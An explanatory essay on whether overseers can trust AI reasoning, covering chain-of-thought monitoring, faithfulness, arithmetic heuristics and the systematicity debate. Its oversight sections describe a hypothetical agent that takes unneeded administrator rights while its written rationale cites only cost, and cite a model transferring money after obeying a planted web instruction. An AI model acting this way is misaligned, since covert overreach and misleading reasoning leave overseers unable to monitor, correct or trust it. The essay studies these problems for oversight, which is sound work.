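# Can oversight trust model reasoning that may be pattern-matching rather than rule-following?

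## What is the difference between matching patterns and following a rule, and why does it matter to an overseer?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write out steps of reasoning before they give an answer. Overseers, the people responsible for a model's safe use, read those steps for signs of error or bad intent. They also score models on reasoning problems to estimate how well the models will do on untested tasks. Both practices assume that the reasoning carries over from the cases the overseer has seen to later ones. Whether it does depends largely on whether the model matches patterns, relying on resemblance to examples from its training, or follows a rule, applying a procedure that works on any input of the right kind. The dispute over whether neural networks can follow rules goes back at least to 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn doubted that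 such networks could explain systematicity, the fact that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John".

### How a model comes to write out its reasoning

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple numerical units. Developers train it on examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between units. In the main training stage, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of "To be or not to", after which a trained model should put most of its probability on "be". To produce text, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The training text often contains trillions of words from websites, books, articles and computer code. The kinds of cases in that text, and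 how often each occurs, make up the model's training distribution. Sums of two-digit numbers are presumably common in it, and sums of forty-digit numbers rare. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its responses, so that it follows instructions.

The objective used to train a system does not fully describe what the system does. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that a system built to predict text can only imitate text. For example, training on "47 + 28 =" favours any internal process that produces 75, and the objective does not determine which one the system learns.

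A chain of thought (CoT) is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. A prompt as simple as "Let's think step by step" can elicit one, and it improves answers to hard problems. This is partly because of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before it produces the next token. But the model also receives everything it has written as input. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the text as a working memory and point out that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through it. For example, a model adding two long numbers can write down a carried 1 and use it in the next column.

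A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further to write long chains of thought, mostly through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* simplifies the method to a repeated cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions and adjusting the network towards the correct ones. One of its examples asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final number from the response. The reward is 1 if that number is 77 and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the model reached it.

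The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version of this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a model named R1-Zero it sampled 16 responses to each question and rewarded a correct answer and the placing of the reasoning between designated tags. The training program then compared each response with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and all 16 follow the format. The correct ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, so the update makes the correct ones more likely and the others less likely. Every part of a response gets the same advantage, so a lucky guess in a correct response is reinforced as much as a valid step. DeepSeek deliberately did not constrain the content of the reasoning. R1-Zero's text was sometimes hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for its successor, R1,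 DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

Rewards of this kind depend on whether the answer is right, and hardly at all on whether the text accurately describes how the model found it. Korbak and colleagues see a safety advantage in this, because a chain of thought that isn't trained to look good may contain things that a polished final answer would leave out, such as an intention to misbehave. The advantage holds only to the extent that developers avoid training the reasoning text, and DeepSeek partly trained it, since R1's safety reward covers the reasoning as well as the final answer.

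### Three ways to add two numbers

Suppose a learner is trained on the sums of most, but not all, pairs of two-digit numbers. It could memorize these sums in a table and answer 47 + 28 by looking up the stored result, 75.

Or it could combine several rough heuristics. One gets the last digit of the answer from the last digits of the two numbers (7 and 8 give a 5). Another adds the tens (4 and 2 give 6). A third adds an extra ten whenever both last digits are 5 or more. Together they also give 75. But the third heuristic misses the extra ten for pairs such as 7 and 4, which add up to more than ten even though one digit is below 5.

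Or it could carry, as schoolchildren do, by adding the rightmost column, writing down the last digit of the result, taking any 1 over to the next column, and repeating until no columns are left.

| Sum | In training? | Remembered sums | Heuristics | Carrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 + 28 | yes | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 47 + 24 | yes | 71 | 61 | 71 |
| 36 + 52 | no | no entry | 88 | 88 |
| 48 + 23 | no | no entry | 61 | 71 |
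| 4,738 + 2,594 | no | no entry | 7,222 | 7,332 |

An examiner who asked only for 47 + 28 could not tell which method was used. Over the full range of two-digit sums, the heuristics are right for 80 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so their results look like those of a decent pupil who makes occasional mistakes. They do much worse on longer numbers, because the cue has to be right in every column but the leftmost and it ignores any 1 carried from the column before. For two random ten-digit numbers, the heuristics give the right total only about one time in ten, whereas carrying always does if done without mistakes.

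A model is pattern-matching when it answers by comparing a new case with cases seen in training, or by substituting new details into them, so its success depends on how well those cases cover the new one. It is following a rule when it applies a procedure that works on every input of the right form, whatever the input's content and however rare it was in training. The table is a clear case of pattern-matching, and the carrying procedure is a clear case of rule-following. The heuristics are harder to classify because they produce an answer for any two numbers, but how often the answer is right depends on which numbers come up.

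Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a decision rule a shortcut if it passes tests that resemble the training data but fails when conditions change. They place shortcuts between rules that fit only the training examples and the solution the designers intended. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, draw a similar distinction when they ask whether language models do arithmetic by memory, by heuristics or by a robust algorithm. Testers can miss a shortcut because it may produce no errors on their tests. If the training sums included only pairs of last digits that the heuristics handle correctly, the heuristics would score 100 percent on any new sample of the same kind. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, no test on data from the same distribution could then distinguish them from the intended procedure.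 Testers would need an out-of-distribution test, in which the cases differ from the training cases in some stated respect, such as length.

Pattern-matching can do more than recall memorized cases. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives it an exact definition. Suppose the training data contain 2 + 5 + 1 and 3 + 4 + 1, which both total 8. That is some evidence that "2 + 5" and "3 + 4" are interchangeable. A learner that has also seen 2 + 5 + 6 = 13 can then swap one fragment for the other and answer 3 + 4 + 6, a sum it has never seen. Formally, two fragments are equivalent if they occur in at least *k* shared contexts in the data and give the same result in all of them, so a higher *k* requires stronger evidence. The data's coverage is the set of inputs that chains of such swaps can reach from the training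 data, and the paper defines pattern-matching as generalization within that set. Coverage depends on the data and not on the model, so for simple tasks of fixed length an algorithm can compute it before anyone tests a model.

Outside the coverage, a learner has to rely on something other than pattern matching. Chang and colleagues suggest two possibilities. The learner might use a property that holds for all inputs, such as the fact that the order of numbers doesn't change their sum. Or it might reuse a single operation in several places, as in carrying, which repeats the same small step in column after column.

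Real systems can mix these methods. Carrying itself uses a small memorized table, the hundred sums of single digits. An adult probably remembers 250 + 250, rounds to check a restaurant bill, and carries when the exact figure matters. Millière and Buckner, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, contrast computations that depend on their particular content with computations that run the same way whatever the content, and they note that human thought seems to use both. For example, people accept an invalid argument more readily if they already believe its conclusion. A model might likewise carry correctly up to twenty digits and fall back on cues after that, or add bare numbers correctly but go wrong when the same numbers appear in a story about apples. Because the difference is one of degree and scope, an overseer does better to ask how much of a model's success comes from the general procedure,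 and over what range of inputs the procedure holds, than whether the model "really" follows the rule.

### What overseers do with the reasoning

The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A model's written reasoning can help with all three. According to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is now typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the text in which it plans them. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies among the things such a monitor should catch.

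Chains of thought can be blunt. Korbak and colleagues cite reasoning that contained "Let's hack" and, from a model that had obeyed an instruction planted in a web page, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor that saw only the actions would have seen the transfer but not the reason for it. Developers rely on this sort of evidence to make models monitorable, which roughly means that an observer can detect a given behaviour. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) describes monitorability as a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, the company's structured arguments that a system is safe, and reports that OpenAI has so far relied partly on chains of thought to achieve it.

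Overseers also score reasoning, using sets of problems meant to show how well a model reasons and so how it will do on other problems. Millière and Buckner caution that performance is only defeasible evidence of competence. A model may score well because its training text included the test items or close relatives of them, or because a superficial pattern happens to correlate with the right answers. It may also score badly for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. If an examiner took all the test sums from the learner's training data, a learner that had only memorized those sums would get full marks, and the examiner would not find out that it couldn't solve a new one such as 4,738 + 2,594.

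An overseer can score a model's answers without reading its written steps, but has to assume that the process behind those answers extends to new problems. Reading the steps helps only if they are related to that process, and an overseer who relies on them also has to assume that reasoning that was informative during testing will stay informative once the model is deployed.

### Correct reasoning and revealing reasoning

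An overseer therefore has to find out both whether the model's reasoning will be correct on new cases and whether it is faithful, since neither property guarantees the other. Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer.

Oversight is easiest when a model adding numbers writes out each column and each carried 1, its answer depends on those steps, and its method works for numbers of any length. The overseer can then check the steps and predict, with some confidence, what the model will do on the next sum.

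A model's reasoning can be sound and still leave out the real basis for its choice. Imagine an agent, a model that acts through software tools, asked to plan the move of a company's files to new servers. Its plan is good, its argument for the plan is valid, and it would plan equally well for networks unlike any in its training. But another plan was equally good, and the agent chose this one because it left the agent with administrator rights it did not need. The written argument mentions only cost. An evaluation of planning skill would rightly give this agent a high mark, and a reader who checked the argument line by line would find no mistake.

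A model can report its reasoning faithfully even when that reasoning is bad. For example, a model that adds 47 and 24 might write that 7 and 4 are not both large, so there is nothing to carry and the answer is 61. If that cue produced the answer, the text is faithful even though the arithmetic is wrong. This failure is fairly easy for an overseer to spot and anticipate, because the text shows the mistake and gives enough information to predict that the model will get 48 + 23 wrong in the same way.

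Finally, a model can lack both properties. For example, it might recall from its training that 47 + 28 is 75, then write a neat column addition that played no part in getting the answer. Given 4,738 + 2,594, which it can't recall, it might write an equally neat column addition with a wrong total. An overseer who had read only the first addition would be misled about how the model got 75 and would wrongly expect it to get the next sum right.

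The two questions are more closely linked on long problems, because a transformer that needs many dependent steps has to write some of its working in the text. But Korbak and colleagues warn that even then, the visible reasoning may look harmless while the reasoning an overseer would most want to see stays inside the network.

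## What did the systematicity debate establish?

A child who has learned to carry can add 47 and 28 in either order, but one who has only memorized sums might know 47 + 28 and not 28 + 47. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human thought does not have gaps of this kind. Neural networks could easily have them, they argued, so networks are a poor theory of the mind. They were criticizing connectionism, the attempt to explain thinking with neural networks, and defending the older "classical" view that thinking works like a computer program, by operating on symbols that can have other symbols as parts. Today's language models descend from the connectionist networks, and philosophers now apply the argument to them.

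### The argument of 1988

Both camps agreed that minds contain representations, inner states that stand for things, but disagreed about whether those states have parts. On the classical view, the representation of "John loves the girl" contains separate symbols for John, loving and the girl, in an arrangement that marks who loves whom, and mental processes respond to that arrangement. In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, a single unit or pattern of activity stands for the whole thought. A diagram may label one unit "A and B" and another "A", but the labels have no effect on the network. Activity passes from one unit to the other because their connection grew strong when the two were active together in training.

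Their case rests on four features of thought. The oldest is productivity, the ability to handle longer or deeper structures than any met before. People can in principle understand indefinitely many sentences, much as knowing how to add covers indefinitely many sums, and a finite brain could manage this by applying the same rules again and again to a finite stock of parts. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted that people have any such unlimited ability, since hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn put that down to limited memory. People have no trouble with "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also nests one clause inside another, and they do better on hard sentences when they have pencil and paper. A classical machine can likewise get more memory without any change to its program, whereas adding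 units to a network changes the network itself. (A language model that writes a chain of thought partly escapes this contrast, because it can write more text while its connections stay the same.)

Since connectionists rejected the premise of unlimited ability, Fodor and Pylyshyn put more weight on systematicity, which doesn't need it. They compared native speakers with someone who has memorized a huge phrase book. That person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have this kind of gap in their grammar. They can have one in their vocabulary, where knowing "cat" doesn't help with "deciduous conifer", so the claim is only about grammar. Fodor and Pylyshyn also bet that systematicity extends to animals, since it would be very odd to find a creature that could learn to pick the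 picture where the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger.

Compositionality adds that a word contributes roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs. Without that, sharing words would not make two sentences related in meaning, as the idiom "kicked the bucket" shows. Reasoning also depends on compositionality. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, we can infer that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "slower than" means the same thing each time.

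Inferential coherence is systematicity applied to reasoning. Anyone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and from a version with four people, can also infer it from a version with three. A network that has a separate unit for each of those premises could make the first two inferences but fail to make the third.

Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows.

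1. Abilities to think and to infer come in structurally related families. Whoever can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John.
2. This holds so widely that it cannot be an accident, and a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Representations with shared parts, and processes that respond to how the parts fit together, explain it.
4. Representations without parts do not, because a network could have either ability without the other.
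5. A network that does have such parts and processes is a classical symbol system built out of units, in the way that a computer is a symbol system built out of transistors.

Connectionist networks therefore either fail to explain systematicity or explain it only by implementing the classical theory. In the second case, they describe the mind's hardware but add nothing new about thinking.

### Systematic by accident or by design

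Step 4 is compatible with a network behaving systematically. An engineer could, for example, always add a unit for "the girl loves John" when adding one for "John loves the girl". Fodor and Pylyshyn considered this policy and found it irrelevant, because it only stipulates what they wanted explained. They asked for a mechanism that makes every mind of the relevant kind systematic.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the difference with a language of four sentences: *a* relates to *a*, *a* to *b*, *b* to *a* and *b* to *b*. A mind could store all four in a table and use them perfectly, and for so small a language that may even be the most efficient method. But if every speaker had all four sentences, the table would not explain why, because a table could just as easily hold only three. A grammar with two names and one relation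 would explain it, because whatever allows one sentence also allows the rest.

The argument concerns the range of systems that a design permits, so perfect behaviour from one system cannot answer it. It is unusual to judge a machine by what else its design permits, and much of the later dispute was about whether any design meets that standard.

### Structure without visible parts

The most developed reply came from Paul Smolensky, a connectionist. As Goodale and Mascarenhas note, he accepted that systematicity follows almost automatically in symbol systems but takes real ingenuity to achieve in networks. He proposed representing a sentence by binding each word to its role and adding the results. Words and roles are both vectors, lists of numbers that a network can hold as levels of activity. Binding multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, an operation called the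 tensor product.

This example uses John = (1, 2) and Mary = (3, 5), with the roles lover = (1, 1) and loved = (1, −1). It leaves out the relation "loves", which would need its own role.

John as lover: (1×1, 1×1, 2×1, 2×1) = (1, 1, 2, 2)

Mary as loved: (3×1, 3×−1, 5×1, 5×−1) = (3, −3, 5, −5)

"John loves Mary" is the sum: (4, −2, 7, −3)

Four units with those activities now hold the sentence. To find the lover, the network multiplies the first pair of numbers, (4, −2), by the lover vector, (1, 1), adds the products and divides by 2, which gives 1. The second pair, (7, −3), gives 2 in the same way. The result, (1, 2), is John. Using the loved vector, (1, −1), instead gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (7 + 3)/2 = 5, and (3, 5) is Mary. The names don't interfere because the role vectors are at right angles (1×1 + 1×−1 = 0), so reading out one role cancels the contribution of the name in the other.

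"Mary loves John" becomes (4, 2, 7, 3). The scheme therefore represents the two sentences differently while building them from the same components, and it works immediately for a third name that no one has bound before. Role vectors of two numbers can fully separate only two roles, so richer sentences need longer vectors and more units.

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) objected in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* that the pattern for "John loves Mary" does not really contain John. Anyone who writes the sentence must write "John", but when four units take the values 4, −2, 7 and −3, each value mixes both names, and none carries John's 1 or John's 2. John's own pattern occurs only if something extracts it, and a pattern that does not occur cannot cause anything. They added that if the network does extract the names and then works on them, it is running a classical program.

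Tim van Gelder argued that this dilemma rests on too narrow a view of what it is to have parts. A written sentence physically contains its parts, which he called concatenative compositionality. A whole has what he called functional compositionality if general and reliable procedures can build it from its parts and recover them from it. Smolensky's vectors meet only the functional standard, and van Gelder saw this as a non-classical kind of structure that offered a real alternative to both sides of the dilemma.

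The example above gives him some support. A network can turn "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John" just by reversing the signs of the second and fourth numbers, so that (4, −2, 7, −3) becomes (4, 2, 7, 3). This works for any two names, and the network never has to extract either one. The combined pattern can therefore drive a process that depends on who loves whom, even though no unit stands for John. This seems a fair answer to the complaint about causes, at least for operations of this sort.

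Smolensky's tensor products don't show that networks must be systematic. He chose them because they are systematic, and nothing about networks in general required him to. Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that showing a network can be systematic doesn't explain why a mind has to be. The two sides never settled the matter. *On being systematically connectionist*, a paper from the 1990s, lists several researchers' models that had been proposed as meeting the challenge, and reports that no major defender of the classical view was known to have conceded in print that any of them did. Fodor (1997) was still rejecting Smolensky's solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, describing it as vectors that encode classical trees.

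### Do symbols guarantee anything?

Kenneth Aizawa applied the demand to the classicists who had made it. Suppose a symbol system has the names John, Mary and Sue, the relation "loves", and a grammar in which only John may come before the verb and only Mary or Sue after it. The system is classical by any ordinary standard, because its representations have parts and its processes respond to how those parts fit together. Yet it can represent that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. Systematicity follows only if one also assumes that the grammar treats all names alike. A connectionist who assumes tensor products seems to be doing much the same thing. According to *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024), Robert Hadley similarly objected in 1997 that strict necessity was too strong a demand, because a programmer could make a classical system fail too.

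Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that such systems are possible but reply that symbol systems are systematic by default. The grammar with a special rule for John is more complicated than the one without, and the complication would need a justification. Similarly, Ptolemy could explain why Venus never strays far from the Sun in the sky only by adding an assumption that tied its motion to the Sun's. Copernicus needed no extra assumption, because he gave Venus a smaller orbit than the Earth's. A theory that explains systematicity without an extra assumption is better than one that has to add one for the same reason.

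That is a reasonable argument, but it is weaker than the original. "By default" compares how many assumptions each theory needs, so a particular symbol system could still have a gap. David Chalmers found a further problem in 1993, which Russin and colleagues also report. Everyone agrees that a network can implement a classical system. But the argument that networks are unsystematic relies on basic features that all networks have, so it implies that even networks implementing classical systems are unsystematic, which is absurd. The argument needs an exception for those networks, which Fodor and Pylyshyn never included.

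Other critics attacked the premise that human thought is systematic. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, describes some who denied it and others who claimed not to understand it, and he defends it by spelling out what it means. Fodor and Pylyshyn had themselves allowed that it is uncertain exactly how systematic natural languages are. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a failure of systematicity. In an example from Goodale and Mascarenhas, a man who has had a bad experience with someone called Bill might stumble over "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not over a similar sentence about other people. They would say that his ability is systematic but his history interfered with his use of it. Russin and colleagues raise the more troubling possibility that people generalize systematically only in areas where evolution or earlier learning has prepared them.

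If people are only partly systematic, a theory of the human mind has less to explain, and a network with occasional gaps in its systematicity may be a good model of the mind. This helps connectionist psychologists more than it helps anyone who has to rely on a machine, because the machine still has those gaps even if people have similar ones.

### How new does a new case have to be?

In 1994, Robert Hadley made the discussion more testable by asking how far a learner can generalise beyond its training sentences. He distinguished three grades of systematicity. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) uses these grades to assess current benchmarks. Suppose a learner has met only these sentences: "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John", "Mary loves Jim", "John loves Sue" and "John knows that Jim loves Mary".

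| Grade | What the learner can handle | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | New combinations of words, each in a position it has already occupied | "Mary loves John" |
| Quasi | The same, inside sentences with embedded clauses of a familiar form | "Jim knows that Mary loves John" |
| Strong | Words in positions they never occupied in training, with or without embedding | "Sue loves John" |

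Going from "John loves Mary" to "Mary loves John" can therefore be an easy test or a hard one, depending on the training data. The learner needs only weak systematicity if the data include sentences where Mary loves someone and sentences where someone loves John, but it needs strong systematicity if Mary appears only as someone loved.

A learner could reach the weak grade with a representation that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized. The network researcher Geoffrey Hinton had proposed features that combine a person with a role, so that "John as lover" and "John as loved" are separate items. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that these items are no more related to each other than either is to "has a handle". A network with such features could get "Mary loves John" right by combining "Mary as lover" with "John as loved". But if Sue had appeared in its training only as the person loved, it would fail on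 "Sue loves John", because it would have no item for "Sue as lover" and could not derive one from "Sue as loved".

A thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans has the same limit. Russin and colleagues describe his toy language, in which ten names and ten predicates form 100 sentences. A speaker who knew the 20 word meanings and a rule for combining them would agree on every sentence with a speaker who had learned 100 separate sentence meanings. Evans suggested telling them apart by teaching each a sentence that combines a new name with the old predicate F, then testing that name with G and H. The speaker who had learned sentences separately would not understand the new combinations. But the test requires only weak systematicity, because the name has already appeared in the position where it is tested. It would therefore detect a speaker relying purely on a list, but not Hinton's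 role-bound features.

Based on Evans's numbers, the amount of training a learner needs may also be evidence of whether it is systematic. Three slots with ten possible words each give 30 parts but 1,000 combinations, and the gap widens with every added slot. Vegner and colleagues argue that the amount of data a systematic learner needs should grow in line with the number of concepts, while the amount an unsystematic learner needs should grow exponentially.

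### Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument was about representations, but most tests measure behaviour. Vegner and colleagues think researchers have often confused the two, and that many who say they have met the 1988 challenge have shown only that a network gives the right answers.

Research in animal psychology shows that success on a task can lead experimenters to infer the wrong ability. To test whether animals grasp the idea of "same", experimenters showed them a pair of matching shapes and asked them to choose between another matching pair and a mismatched one. Some animals did well, but later work found that certain animals were responding to how much variety a set of items contained, which is enough to solve the task without any idea of sameness.

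Vegner and colleagues apply Hadley's grades and find that many benchmarks test less than their names suggest. The systematicity test in PCFG SET, an artificial language of string-editing operations, withholds certain pairs of operations from training. Each operation has probably already appeared in most of the positions where the test uses it, so the test measures weak systematicity. The productivity test, which trains on up to eight operations and tests on nine or more, requires at least quasi-systematicity. Several image benchmarks recombine colours and shapes, but colour always applies to the inside of a shape, not its outline, so no concept appears in a new role. The random split of SCAN, a widely used set of artificial commands, probably also tests only weak systematicity.

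The difficulty is worse for large language models because outsiders do not know what the training text contained. Vegner and colleagues suggest that researchers may therefore have to restrict claims of strong systematicity to models they have trained themselves.

A test can also underestimate a model. A model that fails a test that does require systematicity may lack systematic representations, or it may have them but be unable to use them. Vegner and colleagues compare this with young children, who may fail to look for a hidden toy because they are distracted rather than because they think it no longer exists. One transformer they discuss learned a task built from a few hidden variables. Researchers could decode the variables from its internal activity, but the model did not use them on combinations outside its training, and it failed. So finding a structured representation is not enough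 either. Researchers also have to show that the model's answers depend on it, for example by altering the representation and checking whether the answers change as predicted.

Good performance also doesn't guarantee a coherent representation. A transformer trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan predicted the next turn very accurately. When researchers forced it off its chosen route, the share of valid routes fell sharply, and its predictions implied streets that do not exist.

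### The argument applied to language models

Philosophers now disagree more about what language models' success with new sentences means than about whether the models can handle them. Russin and colleagues think modern networks have plausibly escaped the first half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, the charge that networks cannot reproduce systematic behaviour. They are not persuaded by the second half, that a network which does reproduce it is only implementing a classical symbol system. Such a network could be doing so, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote as if it must be. That would be guaranteed only if anything that behaves systematically counted as classical by definition, and the classical theory would then rename the behaviour rather than explain it. Russin and colleagues would rather examine the networks' internal mechanisms, which they expect to resemble classical ones in some ways and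 differ in others.

There is some evidence of this sort. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer trained to follow chains of variables in short programs, where one variable takes its value from another. It first relied on shallow heuristics tied to particular contents and later developed a general mechanism that used its internal vectors somewhat like memory addresses. They also report that, on some tasks, full-scale language models keep track of which attribute belongs to which thing by adding a kind of identifying tag to the vectors for both. This tagging distantly resembles Smolensky's scheme, but the models learned it in training.

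The same survey reports that language models can develop a circuit for syllogisms that works regardless of content, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when a valid conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. This should temper optimism, because a model may contain a general procedure and still not always follow it. Fodor and Pylyshyn's framework does not easily account for this, because it is about what kind of architecture a mind has, not which of several processes determines the output on a given occasion.

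Goodale and Mascarenhas take the firmest position, concluding that networks without special built-in constraints neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity. The claim about explanation deserves more confidence, because it follows from the nature of the architecture and no test score could refute it. The claim about behaviour is empirical, and their own experiments used transformers trained on tiny artificial languages by meta-learning. Those results are a good reason to distrust announcements that the challenge is over, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a leading model of late 2026 will fail on a new sentence.

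Millière and Buckner trace much of the dispute to a disagreement about what to model. Some want to model the guaranteed competence of an ideal symbol system, and others the uneven performance of actual people. An overseer is instead concerned with whether a particular model will do the right thing on cases nobody has checked.

### Evidence and guarantees in oversight

A company of 200 people might use a language model to decide whether one employee may approve another's expenses. That makes 39,800 ordered pairs of employees (200 × 199). If an ordinary program made the decision instead, an inspector could read the code to check that names enter only as variables and that no line treats anyone specially. Aizawa's example shows why the second check is needed. The inspector could then infer from a few tests how the program would treat every pair.

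With the model, the overseer has only the tested pairs as evidence. Suppose the model gets 2,000 randomly chosen pairs right. By a standard statistical rule, the overseer can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 3 in 2,000, or 0.15 percent. That is good evidence, but the model could still be wrong on nearly 60 of the 39,800 pairs. The estimate also requires a random sample. If the testers mostly tried junior staff seeking approval from their managers, they would know little about how the model handles managers seeking approval from their junior staff. The systematicity debate explains why an overseer can't assume that a model that handles one direction also handles the other, as one would with a person who understood the rule.

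The debate gives no reason to expect that the model will fail on those pairs. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that nothing about networks in general rules out gaps, but a particular trained network could still have none. If researchers found the mechanism behind the model's decisions and showed that nothing overrides it in the relevant range, the overseer would have assurance closer to the inspector's. Systematicity also doesn't make a system correct. A program with the approval rule written backwards would be systematically wrong, although its errors would be easy to predict.

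Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument also leaves open whether the model's written reasoning is faithful. The model might justify each approval in steps that have the structure the classical theory describes, with the same names recurring in different roles and a conclusion that follows from the form of the premises. But the argument was about the process that produces such sentences, and structured sentences do not show that the process has the same structure.

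## Can neural networks combine known parts in new ways without writing out steps?

The 1988 argument concerned what networks in general can be guaranteed to do. Experimenters usually ask the narrower question of how often a particular network fails on new combinations of things it has learned. Most of the networks in these experiments map a command straight to an answer, with no written steps for an overseer to read, so only the correctness of the answer can be judged. These networks often combine known parts correctly, and how often they do depends largely on which combinations their training included.

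### One new verb

Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced a test named SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity*. It has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, each with one correct translation into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means two left turns, one jump and three walks. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and are an older design than the transformer.

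After training on a random 80 percent of the commands, the best network translated 99.8 percent of the rest correctly. A network trained on only 4 percent of the commands translated about 93 percent of the others correctly.

Then Lake and Baroni held back one verb's combinations. The training data contained "jump" only by itself, many times over, along with "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. The test asked for "jump twice", "jump opposite left and run twice" and so on. Anyone who knows what "run", "run twice" and "jump" mean can work these out, but the best network got 1.2 percent right. (In Hadley's terms this is a test of strong systematicity, because "jump" had never stood in front of "twice".)

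The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" reached 90.3 percent accuracy, probably because the action of turning left also occurs in other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had seen how it fits into longer sequences. More examples also helped with "jump". With 8 different combinations in training, accuracy on the rest was 38.3 percent, and with 32 it was 88.4 percent. Someone who grasped the rule would go from failure to success almost at once, so this gradual climb looks more like learning case by case. Some mistakes also suggest this, such as when one network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

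Networks trained on sequences of up to 22 actions also did poorly on longer ones, getting at best 20.8 percent right when the answer needed 24 to 48 actions. The best network's score rose to 60.2 percent when it was told how long the answer should be, so stopping too early explained only some of the errors.

Two more benchmarks, COGS and CFQ, appeared in 2020 and used more natural language. COGS asks a network to turn sentences into logical formulas. For example, "A balloon was drawn by Emma" becomes a statement that there is a balloon, that it is the thing drawn and that Emma drew it. COGS tests 21 kinds of generalization, of which 18 involve new uses of words and 3 involve new sentence structures. CFQ asks a network to translate questions into database queries. Its training and test sets contain the same basic parts in similar proportions, but the combinations of those parts differ as much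 as possible. This method lets a tester vary how new the combinations are, whereas SCAN's "jump" test only withholds them from training.

### Practice at learning new words

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, later found a way to train networks that solved the "jump" problem almost completely. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, gives a network practice at learning new words. They trained a small transformer on 100,000 episodes, each with its own miniature language. In each language, four words stood for coloured circles and three for operations, such as repeating the previous colour three times. The network received up to 14 worked examples and had to translate new instructions in the same language. Because the words changed meaning between episodes, the network had to infer their meanings from the examples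 instead of memorizing them. Its connections stayed fixed at test time.

Lake and Baroni gave one of these languages to 25 people, who answered 80.7 percent of the new instructions correctly. The network got 82.4 percent when it sampled its answers and 100 percent when it always gave its top choice. On outputs longer than any in the examples, people got 72.5 percent and the network got 77.8 percent when it sampled. The network's perfect score is more impressive than its closeness to the human rates, because its training deliberately included typical human errors at about the rate people make them.

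A version of the method also worked on some tests in the older benchmarks. On SCAN's "jump" test, meta-learning lowered a transformer's error rate from 99.27 to 0.22 percent. On the 18 word-based tests in COGS, it lowered the error rate from 6.08 to 0.87 percent. But the method failed every time on SCAN's longer sequences and the three new sentence structures in COGS.

Other researchers disputed what this success meant. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025, last revised January 2026), Woydt, Wüst and colleagues compared the 200 languages set aside for validation with the 100,000 used in training. Apart from the choice of words and colours, 179 of the 200 used a combination of operations that had already occurred in training. The network could therefore have memorized those combinations and needed only to work out which word went with which operation. The overlap doesn't prove that it did,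 but the network's errors are stronger evidence. In one language, one word meant "twice" and another "thrice", and the only example of "twice" also contained "thrice". The network often tripled where it should have doubled, and got only 41 percent of that language's instructions right.

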